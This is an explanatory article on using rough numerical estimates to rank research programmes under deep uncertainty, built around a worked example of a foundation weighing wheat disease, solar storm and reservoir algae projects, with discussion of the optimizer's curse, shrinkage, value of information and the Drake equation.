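# Using rough numerical estimates to set research priorities under deep uncertainty

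## What a rough estimate is and how it ranks research

A rough estimate is an explicit number, range or date that rests largely on judgement because data are scarce. Research funders, engineers, regulators and forecasters make such estimates about events that have never happened, or have happened too rarely to provide reliable statistics. They might estimate the chance of an accident in a new kind of reactor, the year in which a technology will work, or the damage an unfamiliar disease would do. They often use these numbers to decide which research to fund first. Grantmakers call the simplest version a back-of-the-envelope calculation. *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025), from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes it as a rough model of the social return on a possible grant.

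Suppose a foundation has $10 million, enough for one research programme, and three candidates. The first would breed wheat that resists a new fungal disease, the second would look for ways to protect the large transformers in power grids against a severe solar storm, and the third would seek a cheap way to keep toxic algae out of drinking-water reservoirs. The trustees have to choose with almost no data on any of the three. Without numbers, they will probably choose by familiarity, emotional connection or recent events, as philanthropists tend to do according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. A trustee whose town lost its tap water last summer, for example, would vote for the algae programme. A rough estimate is an attempt to give the trustees a better basis for choosing.

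### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Most of the later vocabulary descends from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. His example of a risk is the bursting of champagne bottles. A nearly constant share of the bottles bursts, and since the producer knows the share, the loss is a fixed cost, like labour or materials. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar cases from which to work out a frequency. The boundary is not sharp. Knight allowed for "all gradations" between the insurer's statistics and a wholly unique judgement, and he doubted that anyone ever judges with no basis of comparison.

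Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes Knightian uncertainty to mean that people can identify the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He adds an intermediate case, bounded uncertainty, in which they know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 10% to 20%.

Deep uncertainty is broader. The DMDU (Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty) Society says it exists when the parties to a decision "do not know, or cannot agree on" three things: the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities of the model's inputs, and which consequences to count and how heavily. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, has nearly the same list. The term therefore covers doubt about the model itself, and disagreement as well as ignorance. *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary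 Policy* (2026) applies the idea to central banks, whose policymakers may disagree about which shocks are coming, how interest rates affect the economy, or how much inflation matters relative to unemployment. The foundation's trustees could disagree in the same three ways. They might agree on the chance of a solar storm but not on whether the grid would stay down for days or months.

Under deep uncertainty, according to i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty*, people can list plausible futures but cannot order them by likelihood or importance. This makes ranking research difficult, because a rough estimate requires that ordering. Some planners therefore do without agreed probabilities and look for a plan that works tolerably well in many futures, as a study of the Colorado River did. The alternative is to write down a credence, or a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability.

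An online essay, *Risk and uncertainty*, argues that people nearly always have some grounds for a credence in such cases. For example, anyone would say that a new virus is more likely to kill fewer than one million people than more than one trillion, which is more people than there are on Earth. That seems right, but it is a weak result because it rules out only the absurd answers. It still leaves everything from one death to a million, a range of six orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Sunstein repeats a harder case from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to see who would act on it.

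In Knight's own view, people in business form the best estimate they can and then judge how far to trust it. He thought that whether the uncertainty could be measured made no difference to how people act on a single decision. His main reservation was that errors tend to cancel, up to a point, when the same person makes many decisions. A funder making a hundred grants can therefore rely on rough numbers more comfortably than a foundation making only one.

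### Building the estimate

An estimate that other people can check starts with a precisely stated question. "Will a solar storm in the next twenty years leave ten million people without mains power for a month?" is much better than "Will a solar storm cause serious trouble?", which is no use because two trustees could watch the same storm and answer differently. Helgeson (2018) points out in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* that formal decision theory takes this step for granted. The theory starts from a table of actions, states of the world and the consequence of each action in each state, but somebody has to draw up that table before calculating anything.

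Researchers must choose how finely to divide the states. Helgeson describes an illustrative study of Boston's reservoirs in which the researchers split all future climates into those wet enough for the system to meet demand with 95% reliability and those too dry. With only two states, scientists need to supply much less detailed probabilities, and can do so more credibly. The drawback is that "too dry" groups slight shortfalls with ruinous ones.

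Next comes a breakdown into factors that people can judge one at a time. The foundation uses three: the chance that the problem arises within twenty years, the harm if it does, and the share of that harm which the programme would remove. Harm needs a common unit. Coefficient Giving illustrates why with a choice between two gains: 100,000 people earn 10% more for one year, or 1,000 people escape tuberculosis. Nobody can say which is worth more until both are in the same unit. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, sets out the unit that Open Philanthropy built for such comparisons. One unit is the benefit of giving an extra dollar, for one year, to somebody whose income is $50,000, and the value of any rise in income is

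value = $50,000 × people × ln(1 + proportional rise) × years.

Doubling one person's income for a year is worth about 35,000 units, whatever the starting income. The 10% rise for 100,000 people is worth roughly 477 million units. Health gains are converted into the same units using an exchange rate between healthy years and money. The logarithm and the exchange rate both rest partly on moral judgement, so trustees who agree on all the evidence can still rank the programmes differently if they disagree about either one.

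The foundation avoids the exchange rate by counting only years of healthy life. Its first pass uses point estimates, single best guesses without ranges:

| Programme | Chance in 20 years | Healthy years lost if it happens | Share the programme would remove | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheat disease | 30% | 2 million | 5% | 30,000 |
| Solar storm | 5% | 20 million | 1% | 10,000 |
| Reservoir algae | 80% | 10,000 | 10% | 800 |

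The estimate multiplies its inputs together, and the product approximates an expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the problem never arises, the programme saves nothing, so that outcome adds zero. Sunstein quotes John Maynard Keynes on the oddity of this procedure. Keynes wrote that the need to act compels practical people to behave as if they had "a good Benthamite calculation" behind them, with every advantage and disadvantage weighted by its proper probability, even when the probabilities have no scientific basis.

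Since all three programmes cost the same, the products rank them directly, with wheat first, storm second and algae third. If the costs differed, the trustees would divide each product by its programme's cost. A larger funder would also need to allow for diminishing returns, and Oehlsen describes the aim as moving money between causes until the next dollar does equal good in each. Where a direct estimate is too hard or too error-prone, Open Philanthropy instead uses importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for the same quantity. These correspond loosely to the table, where chance times harm is importance and the share removed is mostly tractability. Neglectedness also affects the share removed, because if ten other funders already breed resistant wheat, another $10 million removes less of the harm.

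### Changing one input tenfold

Sensitivity analysis means varying each input to see which ones change the answer. If the storm would cost 200 million healthy years instead of 20 million, its product rises to 100,000 and it ranks first. If the wheat programme would remove only 0.5% of the harm, its product falls to 3,000 and the storm again ranks first. But even if the algae would do ten times the harm in the table, their product is 8,000 and they stay last.

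When the factors multiply, a tenfold change in any one of them changes the product tenfold, so it can only reorder programmes whose products are within a factor of ten of each other. Wheat leads the storm by a factor of three, so one modest error could reverse them. The storm leads the algae by a factor of 12.5, so it would take two sizeable errors, or one very large one, to move the algae out of last place. Some inputs can't change that much. For example, the 30% chance of the wheat disease can rise only a little more than threefold before it reaches 100%. The trustees can drop the algae fairly comfortably, but they have not really settled the choice between wheat and the storm.

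Giving each factor its own range is more informative than testing them all with the same tenfold change, because some factors are much more uncertain than others. Suppose the trustees are 90% confident that the storm's harm lies between 2 million and 200 million healthy years, and that the wheat disease's harm lies between 1 million and 4 million. The best guesses are in the middle of those ranges on a logarithmic scale, but the averages are higher, because a harm at the top of the range raises the average more than one at the bottom lowers it. If the credences follow a bell curve on that scale, the storm's average harm is about 53 million years, and the storm programme's expected value rises from 10,000 to about 27,000. The wheat programme's rises only from 30,000 to about 33,000, so its threefold lead almost disappears without any new evidence about storms or wheat.

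If the trustees rank programmes by their best guesses, they will undervalue any programme whose benefits have a long upper tail. Averages depend heavily on that tail, though, which is the part of the range the trustees know least about. One remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an uncertain estimate back towards what people expected before they made it.

Sometimes a range is enough to make a decision, even without probabilities for the values inside it. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth having because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. Likewise, if the lowest plausible figure for one research programme exceeds the highest for another, the first ranks higher.

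The last part of the estimate is a date for revision, or an event that triggers one. The trustees might agree to redo the table in two years, or as soon as the fungus turns up on a second continent. Without a date or trigger, they can keep allocating money based on an old guess after everyone has forgotten where it came from. The trustees can also consider factors outside the table when deciding on the grant. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, notes that Open Philanthropy's staff also weigh things that are hard to model, such as a grantee's leadership.

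### Four uses of the same number

Ranking requires less accuracy than any other use of the estimates, because only the ratios between programmes matter. If the trustees have overstated every harm threefold, all the products are wrong but the ranking does not change.

Errors matter much more in decisions about timing. Suppose the breeders need twelve years to put resistant seed in farmers' hands. If the disease arrives in five years, the programme is too late to prevent the first losses, and the money might do more good if spent on fungicides. If it arrives in thirty, the foundation could wait for cheaper breeding methods. To choose between these options, the trustees need to estimate the arrival date itself, and making the same ten-year error about the storm would not cancel out an error in that date.

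They can also use the estimate to decide what to study next, and for that the width of a range matters more than its middle. If the other best guesses are right, the storm ranks above the wheat disease once its harm exceeds 60 million healthy years, which is well inside its range of 2 million to 200 million. A small study of how many transformers would fail and how quickly utilities could replace them might therefore change the grant decision, while a more precise figure for the algae almost certainly would not. Analysts call the expected improvement in a decision from further study the value of information. Sunstein cites American federal guidance, in force until 2023, which allowed agencies to defer a decision for lack of data but warned that delay and data-gathering both have costs. He adds that the ignorance that gives agencies a reason to delay also makes the cost of delay hard to calculate.

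Finally, people use estimates to persuade. A campaigner for grid protection can truthfully quote "up to 200 million years of healthy life", and an opponent can quote 2 million from the same range. Audiences rarely see the factors behind the estimate, and people tend to drop the range when they repeat the figure. Even inside a funder, people can read too much into a neat table, and Oehlsen writes of taking care to avoid "mistaking the legibility of our analysis for ultimate truth". The risk is greatest when people use a number for something other than its original purpose. The trustees' figure of 30,000 was good enough to rank wheat above algae, but a minister who reads it in a press release can't tell that it wasn't a forecast of how many years of healthy life the programme would save.

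## When an inaccurate number still ranks options correctly

How much error the foundation's ranking can survive depends mostly on how far apart the programmes really are.

### How often the order comes out wrong

The arithmetic is easier on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gap counts as 1 and a twofold gap as 0.3. Suppose one programme is truly ten times as good as another, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. About two estimates in three then land within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. The order depends only on the difference between the two estimates. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or 0.71. The worse programme comes out ahead only if the error in the difference wipes out the whole gap of 1, and that happens about 8% of the time.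 In general,

chance of the wrong order = Φ(−d / (σ√2)),

where d is the true gap in orders of magnitude, σ is the standard deviation of each error, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x.

| True ratio between programmes | Wrong order, errors of half an order of magnitude | Wrong order, errors of a full order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 34% | 42% |
| 3 | 25% | 37% |
| 10 | 8% | 24% |
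| 100 | 0.2% | 8% |

Mistakes between similar programmes are common, but each one loses relatively little. With errors of half an order of magnitude and a twofold gap in benefit, the trustees choose wrongly a third of the time and lose half the benefit when they do, an average loss of about 17% of what the better programme offers. With a tenfold gap, they lose nine-tenths of the benefit when they choose wrongly, but they do so much less often, so the average loss is only about 7%.

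*Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for how often the best of three equally spaced options ranks first when the estimates contain error. If neighbouring options are two standard deviations of error apart, the best one ranks first 92% of the time. At 0.6 standard deviations, this falls to 59%. When one standard deviation of error is about a factor of three, these gaps correspond to tenfold and roughly twofold differences between neighbouring options.

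All these percentages are calculated from the true gap, but the trustees see only the estimated gap, and a large estimated gap is partly luck. If true values typically vary between programmes by half an order of magnitude, as much as the errors do, then an estimated tenfold lead puts the worse programme first about 16% of the time, compared with 8% when the true gap is tenfold.

Errors shared by all the estimates do much less harm to a ranking. Overstating every harm threefold left the foundation's ranking unchanged. On the logarithmic scale, a shared error shifts both estimates by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If each estimate has a shared error of 0.4 and an error of its own of 0.3, the total is still half an order of magnitude (0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5²), but the chance of misranking a tenfold gap falls from 8% to about 1%. This is a good reason to use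 the same method and sources for every programme on a list, even if they are imperfect. Doing so doesn't help the trustees decide whether any of the programmes is worth $10 million, because the shared error doesn't cancel when an estimate is compared with something outside the list.

### Why the winner's estimate is usually too high

The estimate at the top of the list tends to be too high, even when the order is right. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and has an accurate label. The other nine hold 45 each, with random noise added to their labels, which range from 36 to 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label expects 60 coins and gets 45. The overestimate comes from picking the highest label, since the noise itself had no bias towards optimism.

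Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen programme, which has the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best programme, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate must therefore be at least as large as the best programme's. If the estimates are unbiased, the best programme's overestimate averages zero, so the chosen programme's averages zero or more.

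When three options are equally good, the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average is 1.54. If a funder compares ten equally good programmes and the errors have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, the overestimate averages 0.77 orders of magnitude, so the winner typically looks about six times as good as it is. The overestimate shrinks as the true values get further apart, falling to 0.21 standard deviations when the spacing is two standard deviations. Smith and Winkler originally printed 0.05 for that spacing, then corrected it the following year, citing an error in their simulation. The error did not affect their figures for how often the best option wins.

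Errors shared by the options also reduce the disappointment. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's example in which rival strategies for one research project all depend on the same guess about technical success. If the guess is too high, every strategy looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others.

If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the funder should still pick the programme with the highest one. A statistician's post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), explains that someone who does this expects too much from the choice, but the choice itself isn't bad. Unequal uncertainty does lead to bad decisions, because a very uncertain estimate is more likely to be far too high. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution. Half the estimates had errors with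 a standard deviation of 50 lives per million dollars, and half had errors four times as large. One of the more uncertain charities had the highest estimate 93% of the time, but it usually wasn't the best. A donor who ignored the more uncertain half would have saved nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the highest estimate. That result depends on both groups' true effects coming from the same distribution, which a real funder would not know.

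### Shrinking an estimate towards what was expected

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He objected to ranking charities by a rough formula alone, without adjusting for how well grounded each number was. He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Nearly everyone would trust the second rating more, yet a ranking by average score puts the first restaurant on top.

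A beer-rating website that he describes deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, to every beer. Three five-star reviews then give a rating of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, meaning what a person expected before seeing the estimate. For quantities without a count of reviews, Karnofsky proposed bell curves for both the prior and the error in the estimate. The revised figure is then an average of the two, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

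revised estimate = (m/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, x is the new estimate and σ is the standard deviation of its error.

Suppose an enthusiast tells the trustees that a fourth programme is 100 times as good as a typical one, which is an estimate of 2 on a log10 scale. The trustees' prior has a mean of 0, for a typical programme, and a standard deviation of 0.5. They judge the enthusiast's error to have a standard deviation (σ) of 1, a full order of magnitude. The prior gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and the estimate a weight of 1, so the revised estimate is 2/5, or 0.4. This corresponds to a median of about 2.5 times as good as typical. The revised distribution has a standard deviation of 0.45 on the log scale, which leaves a 19% chance that the programme is worse than typical. The mean is higher than the median, at about 4.3 times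 as good as typical, because the distribution has a long upper tail.

The 0.5 in that calculation was a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Guessed spread of true values (τ) | Weight on the new estimate | What remains of a claimed 100-fold advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6% | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.5-fold |
| 1 | 50% | 10-fold |
| 2 | 80% | 40-fold |

The same problem came up in the comments on Karnofsky's essay, where David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. The typical charity then saves a life for $260 if the middle 95% of such charities span one order of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, but for $4,500 if they span four.

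A former GiveWell analyst argued in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that the correction works well for an organisation with a long record of estimates and measured results, but that most funders have no such record, and "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". The analyst prefers to assess a programme with several different models and to fund work with observable results. Karnofsky himself doubted that anyone could usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula. titotal points out that a correction built on guesses introduces its own errors.

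The objection is right about the size of the corrected number, but it matters less for the ranking. If every programme has the same prior and the same error, shrinkage leaves the order unchanged whatever the prior. If the errors differ, the trustees can test whether their guess at the prior changes the order. Suppose a well-studied programme looks ten times as good as typical, with an error of a quarter of an order of magnitude, and its rival is the enthusiast's programme. If τ is 0.5, meaning that programmes typically differ by a factor of about three, the corrected estimates are 6.3 times typical for the well-studied programme and 2.5 times for the enthusiast's. If τ is 1, meaning a factor of ten, they are 8.7 and 10, so the enthusiast's programme ranks first. The trustees therefore need only judge which of these two spreads is closer to the truth, and they may well have enough experience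 to do that.

The adjustment can be very simple. titotal reports that GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence for the claimed gain in income comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment.

Bell curves are a further assumption, and they matter most for extravagant claims. Karnofsky considers a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of size X whose standard deviation is also X. The revised value is X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. He welcomed this result because it means a stranger can't extort money just by threatening ever greater harm. The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that neither a normal nor a log-normal distribution is right for such cases. He added that even ordinary health programmes depart from the log-normal at both ends, because some do harm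 and others save more money than they cost. The formula is much easier to defend for a 100-fold claim than for a trillion-fold one.

### What it is worth to find out first

A funder unsure of a number can also pay to improve it before choosing. Suppose one project has a sure payoff of 10, and another has a 5% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. The gamble has an expected value of 5, so the funder takes the 10. Now suppose a study could reveal beforehand whether the gamble would pay. In 5% of cases the funder would learn that it will and collect 100, and in the other 95% would take the sure 10. The expected payoff is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 10 = 14.5, and the study is worth up to 4.5. The general formula is

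value of information = average payoff when choosing after the answer − best average payoff when choosing before it.

A study adds value only if its result could change the choice, so a weak study can be worth nothing. If the study is right 90% of the time, whether or not the gamble would pay, a positive result raises the chance of the 100 to 32% and the funder switches to the gamble. Averaged over positive and negative results, the expected payoff is then 13.1. If the study is right only 60% of the time, a positive result raises the chance to about 7%. The gamble is then worth about 7, so the funder takes the sure 10 whatever the study finds. For this choice, a study that is right less than about 68% of the time has no value.

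The 5% was also a rough estimate, but paying for the study would still be the right decision even with a large error in it. If p is the chance that the gamble succeeds, perfect information is worth 90p up to p = 10%, where the two projects tie, and 10 × (1 − p) above that. It is therefore worth at least 4.5 for any p between 5% and 55%. A funder who can buy the answer for 2 should buy it if p is between about 2% and 80%. Research is easiest to justify near a tie, which is also where the ranking is least reliable. The calculation assumes that the sure payoff will still be available when the study ends.

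### Problems of unknown difficulty

The hardest column to fill in in the foundation's table is the share of the harm that each programme would remove, because nobody knows how much work the problem needs. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt modelled problems such as designing an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. He supposes that each problem is solved completely once spending reaches a threshold D, and that spending less achieves nothing. He calls people ignorant of D if they would give no more than about a 30% chance that it lies within any single order of magnitude.

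He then approximates that ignorance with a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y the same chance. The chance of success by the time z has been spent is

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

If the plausible range covers ten orders of magnitude, each has a 10% chance of containing D. Doubling the effort covers 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so it adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success, whether from $1 million to $2 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Under the 30% condition, a doubling adds at most about 9 points.

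Once people have spent z without success, they can rule out every difficulty below z, and the chance of success from one more unit of spending becomes 1/(z × ln(y/z)). For ranking problems, the 1/z factor matters far more than the guess about the upper limit, y. If two problems might each cost anything up to $100 trillion to solve, and researchers have spent $10 million on one and $1 billion on the other, the next dollar is about 71 times as likely to solve the less-studied problem. With an upper limit of $100 billion the ratio would be 50, and with $100,000 trillion it would be 80, so the ratio less than doubles when the guess grows a million-fold. Cotton-Barratt gets the same 1/z from another common model of ignorance, the Pareto distribution, so the result doesn't depend on the exact shape of the distribution either.

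The assumption fails when people know something about the difficulty. If a predictable part of the work requires 1,000 units, success below 1,000 is impossible, and the probability may be concentrated just above it. If a slow but certain method requires 100,000, the probability is concentrated there, and the only open question is whether a quicker method exists. Sometimes researchers can see that they are nowhere near a solution. As Cotton-Barratt says, nobody thinks that an extra $100 today will deliver fusion today. The model also omits the possibility that a problem is unsolvable, unless the user assigns some probability to it. It doesn't fit repetitive work either, such as giving every child a laptop, where twice the money buys roughly twice the laptops.

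To estimate the value of the work, the trustees would still have to multiply the chance of success by how much a solution would be worth, and allow for the possibility that someone else would have solved the problem a few years later.

### Multiplying best guesses

A product of several guesses is less accurate than any one of them. If each of the three factors in the foundation's table has an independent error of half an order of magnitude, their product has an error of 0.87 orders. The chance of misranking two programmes that truly differ tenfold is then about 21%, compared with 8% if each programme's estimate had an error of only half an order.

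The best-known product of guesses is the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L.

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of those stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets in each system with planets. Life arises on a fraction fl of those habitable planets, intelligence on a fraction fi of the planets with life, and a detectable civilisation on a fraction fc of the planets with intelligence. L is the number of years such a civilisation stays detectable.

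*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) collected dozens of published values of N, ranging from 0.0003 to 100 million. Most of the calculations use a single value for each factor. Many give a large N, which makes the lack of evidence for other civilizations look like a paradox.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example to show how multiplying best guesses can mislead. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. With a best guess of 0.1 for every factor, the chance is one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead left 21% of simulated galaxies empty.

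The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. A funder who ranks by expected value can therefore multiply single numbers safely if they are averages and the factors are independent. Single numbers are misleading for judging how likely something is to happen at all. In the full calculation, with ranges for all seven factors, the mean of N is 27 million but the median is 0.32, and the probability that we are alone in the galaxy is about 52%. Anyone deciding whether to pay for a radio search needs that probability much more than the mean.

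The list of factors is still useful, because it shows where the ignorance lies. Sandberg and colleagues estimated how many orders of magnitude of uncertainty current science leaves in each one:

| Factor | Orders of magnitude of uncertainty |
| --- | --- |
| Star formation (R*) | 0.9 |
| Stars with planets (fp) | under 1 |
| Habitable planets per system (ne) | about 2 |
| Planets where life arises (fl) | 200 |
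| Life that becomes intelligent (fi) | 3 |
| Intelligence that becomes detectable (fc) | 2 |
| Years detectable (L) | 8.3 |

The 200 is the researchers' own judgement, based largely on models in which the chance of life starting falls exponentially with the size of the molecules that have to assemble by accident. Other scientists might well choose a much smaller figure, but it could be far lower than 200 and still be the largest in the table. Even when the researchers set every other factor to the most optimistic value in the literature, they found a 41% chance that N is below one.

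A better count of new stars would therefore barely change anyone's view of N, while evidence about how easily life begins could change it enormously. The table doesn't show whether researchers could get such evidence. Chemists might work on the origin of life for decades and remove only a few of the 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty, so a funder would need to estimate separately how much the work could narrow the range before funding it.

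## Arguments for and against stating the number

If scientists' uncertainty about the origin of life spans 200 orders of magnitude, a reader may reasonably ask why anyone should state a number. The most common answer is that people who have to act can't avoid one, because every choice implies a number, stated or not.

### The number implied by a choice

In *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers buying travel insurance for $10. It would refund a $500 airfare, and he estimates a 1% chance of needing it. The insurance is therefore worth 1% of $500, or $5, so he doesn't buy it. A traveller who refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to buy. If only money matters, buying is right only when the chance is above 2%, so the traveller is betting that it is above or below 2% without having thought about it.

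With the other figures in the foundation trustees' first table unchanged, the storm programme beats the wheat programme if the chance of a severe storm is above 15%. Trustees who choose wheat because "nobody can put a probability on a solar storm" are therefore acting as if the chance is below 15%.

Decision theorists have proved several versions of the claim that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected value with some set of probabilities and values. Karnofsky points out that the theorems don't require anyone to write the numbers down, just as people can eat roughly the same number of calories every day without counting them. He also thinks that people probably break the conditions all the time, often without much harm.

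The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* objects that imitating a perfectly consistent reasoner may not help an imperfect one. An experienced poker player benefits from calculating the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of a card game would do better to ask about the rules first, because any odds calculated before then would cover the wrong possibilities. A related result in economics, the theory of the second best, shows that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, satisfying the others may make things worse.

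The trustees are somewhere between the expert and the beginner. They know what a solar storm is and roughly how it damages a grid, but they may have missed how most of the harm would occur. They can't avoid taking a position on whether the chance is above 15%, but they might judge this better by instinct than by calculation.

### Made-up numbers compared with intuition

Scott Alexander defends calculating with invented figures in the Slate Star Codex post *If It’s Worth Doing, It’s Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013). He describes a student who refused to estimate the probability that a computer would break down in a given month, because any figure would be invented. Alexander replies that an invented 5% still conveys that breakdowns are unlikely, and is better than no information even if the true figure is 20%.

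The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, gives a way to check this. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term. Stating 5% when the true probability is 20% adds 0.0225 to the score, while stating 50% adds 0.09. Alexander suggests modelling a total lack of information as a random number between 0 and 100%, which would add 0.17 on average.

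But intuition also contains some information, and Alexander accepts that a more serious objection is that made-up numbers do worse than intuition. He responds with a well-known problem about breast cancer screening. In the usual version, 1% of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false positive to 9.6% of healthy women. Of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and test positive, and about 950 test positive without having it. A woman with a positive result therefore has a 7.8% chance of cancer, but most doctors put it at about 80%. A doctor who has forgotten the 1% and guesses 3% would calculate 20%, and one who guesses 10% would calculate 48%. Both results are closer to the correct answer than 80% is.

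The example favours calculation because the doctor knows the test's error rates and has to guess only one input, whereas the trustees have to guess three for every programme. But their intuition also has a serious weakness, because it can ignore scale. Alexander cites an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Multiplying by the number of victims, as the trustees do in their table, prevents that mistake.

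Alexander recommends looking at both calculation and intuition, because they tend to go wrong in different ways. He worries that calculation alone can lead a person to give everything they own to a cult that promises an enormous reward, a mistake that intuition is good at preventing.

### Checking numbers and locating disagreements

A stated probability also lets other people check the forecaster later. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Most people start out badly overconfident, according to Cold Takes, but training can make them calibrated surprisingly quickly.

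A prediction can only be scored if it answers a precise question, like the trustees' question about ten million people without power. Karnofsky turns "This bill is bad for America" into a prediction that the bill will lead to a debt crisis, a recession or inflation above 3% within two years. A supporter and an opponent can each assign that prediction a probability, and revise it by a stated amount when they get new evidence.

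Breaking a decision into probabilities and values can show where people disagree. Karnofsky describes a US House debate in which one speaker talked about Americans who were suffering and another about the wages of future generations. He couldn't tell whether they disagreed about the effects of the spending or about how much those effects mattered. Two trustees who disagree about wheat and solar storms can compare their tables column by column. They may find they differ only on how long the power would stay off, which they can ask an engineer about.

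The Violet Hour replies that probabilities can also hide a disagreement. One trustee might imagine a storm burning out hundreds of transformers, while another expects grid operators to see the storm coming and switch the transformers off. If the first says 5% and the second says 1%, the small gap between the numbers hides their disagreement about how the event would unfold, and averaging them to 3% would describe neither view. The Violet Hour concludes that people should compare their pictures of how the world works before comparing probabilities, and warns that a community can become so used to exchanging probabilities that it neglects to compare the pictures behind them.

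### False precision and anchoring

An invented number can make its author sound better informed than they are. James Goulding, a reader of Alexander's essay, commented that when somebody says a computer has a fairly small chance of breaking down, he understands that they haven't investigated, but when they say the chance is 0.05, he assumes they got it from a technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should label invented numbers as invented. Another reader wanted a sensitivity analysis every time. A third feared that such a rule would stop people from using numbers at all, and suggested distrusting any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below 1 in 10,000.

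Rounding can remove much of the false precision with little loss of accuracy. Suppose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and a forecaster who knows them exactly rounds each one to the middle of one of k equal bands. Rounding then loses 1/k² of the improvement in Brier score that the exact probabilities would achieve over always saying 50%. Three bands, such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", lose 11% of it, and ten bands lose 1%.

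Rounding a rare event's probability from 0.1% up to 1% worsens the average Brier score by less than 0.0001, but it makes a programme to prevent the event look ten times as valuable. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent Brier score and still rank programmes against rare disasters in the wrong order.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, goes further in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*. He advises against turning a gut feeling into a figure, on the principle that "Numbers should come from numbers". His example is an argument he heard at a conference about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Physicists had published papers showing that it couldn't destroy the world. The speaker assigned at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to an error in the papers' theory, model or calculations. If there was an error, the speaker gave at least another 1 in 1,000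 chance that the collider would destroy the world. In general,

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

However small the physicists make the first term, the speaker's figures keep the second at one in a million or more.

Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might be wrong, but he objected to the figures. He thought they made very shaky reasoning seem authoritative. He also thought they suggested that another physics paper might lower them, even though the speaker could make the same argument about any paper. He would rather debate a general rule of banning experiments whenever the safety argument might contain a mistake, because people would then think of more past cases and more consequences.

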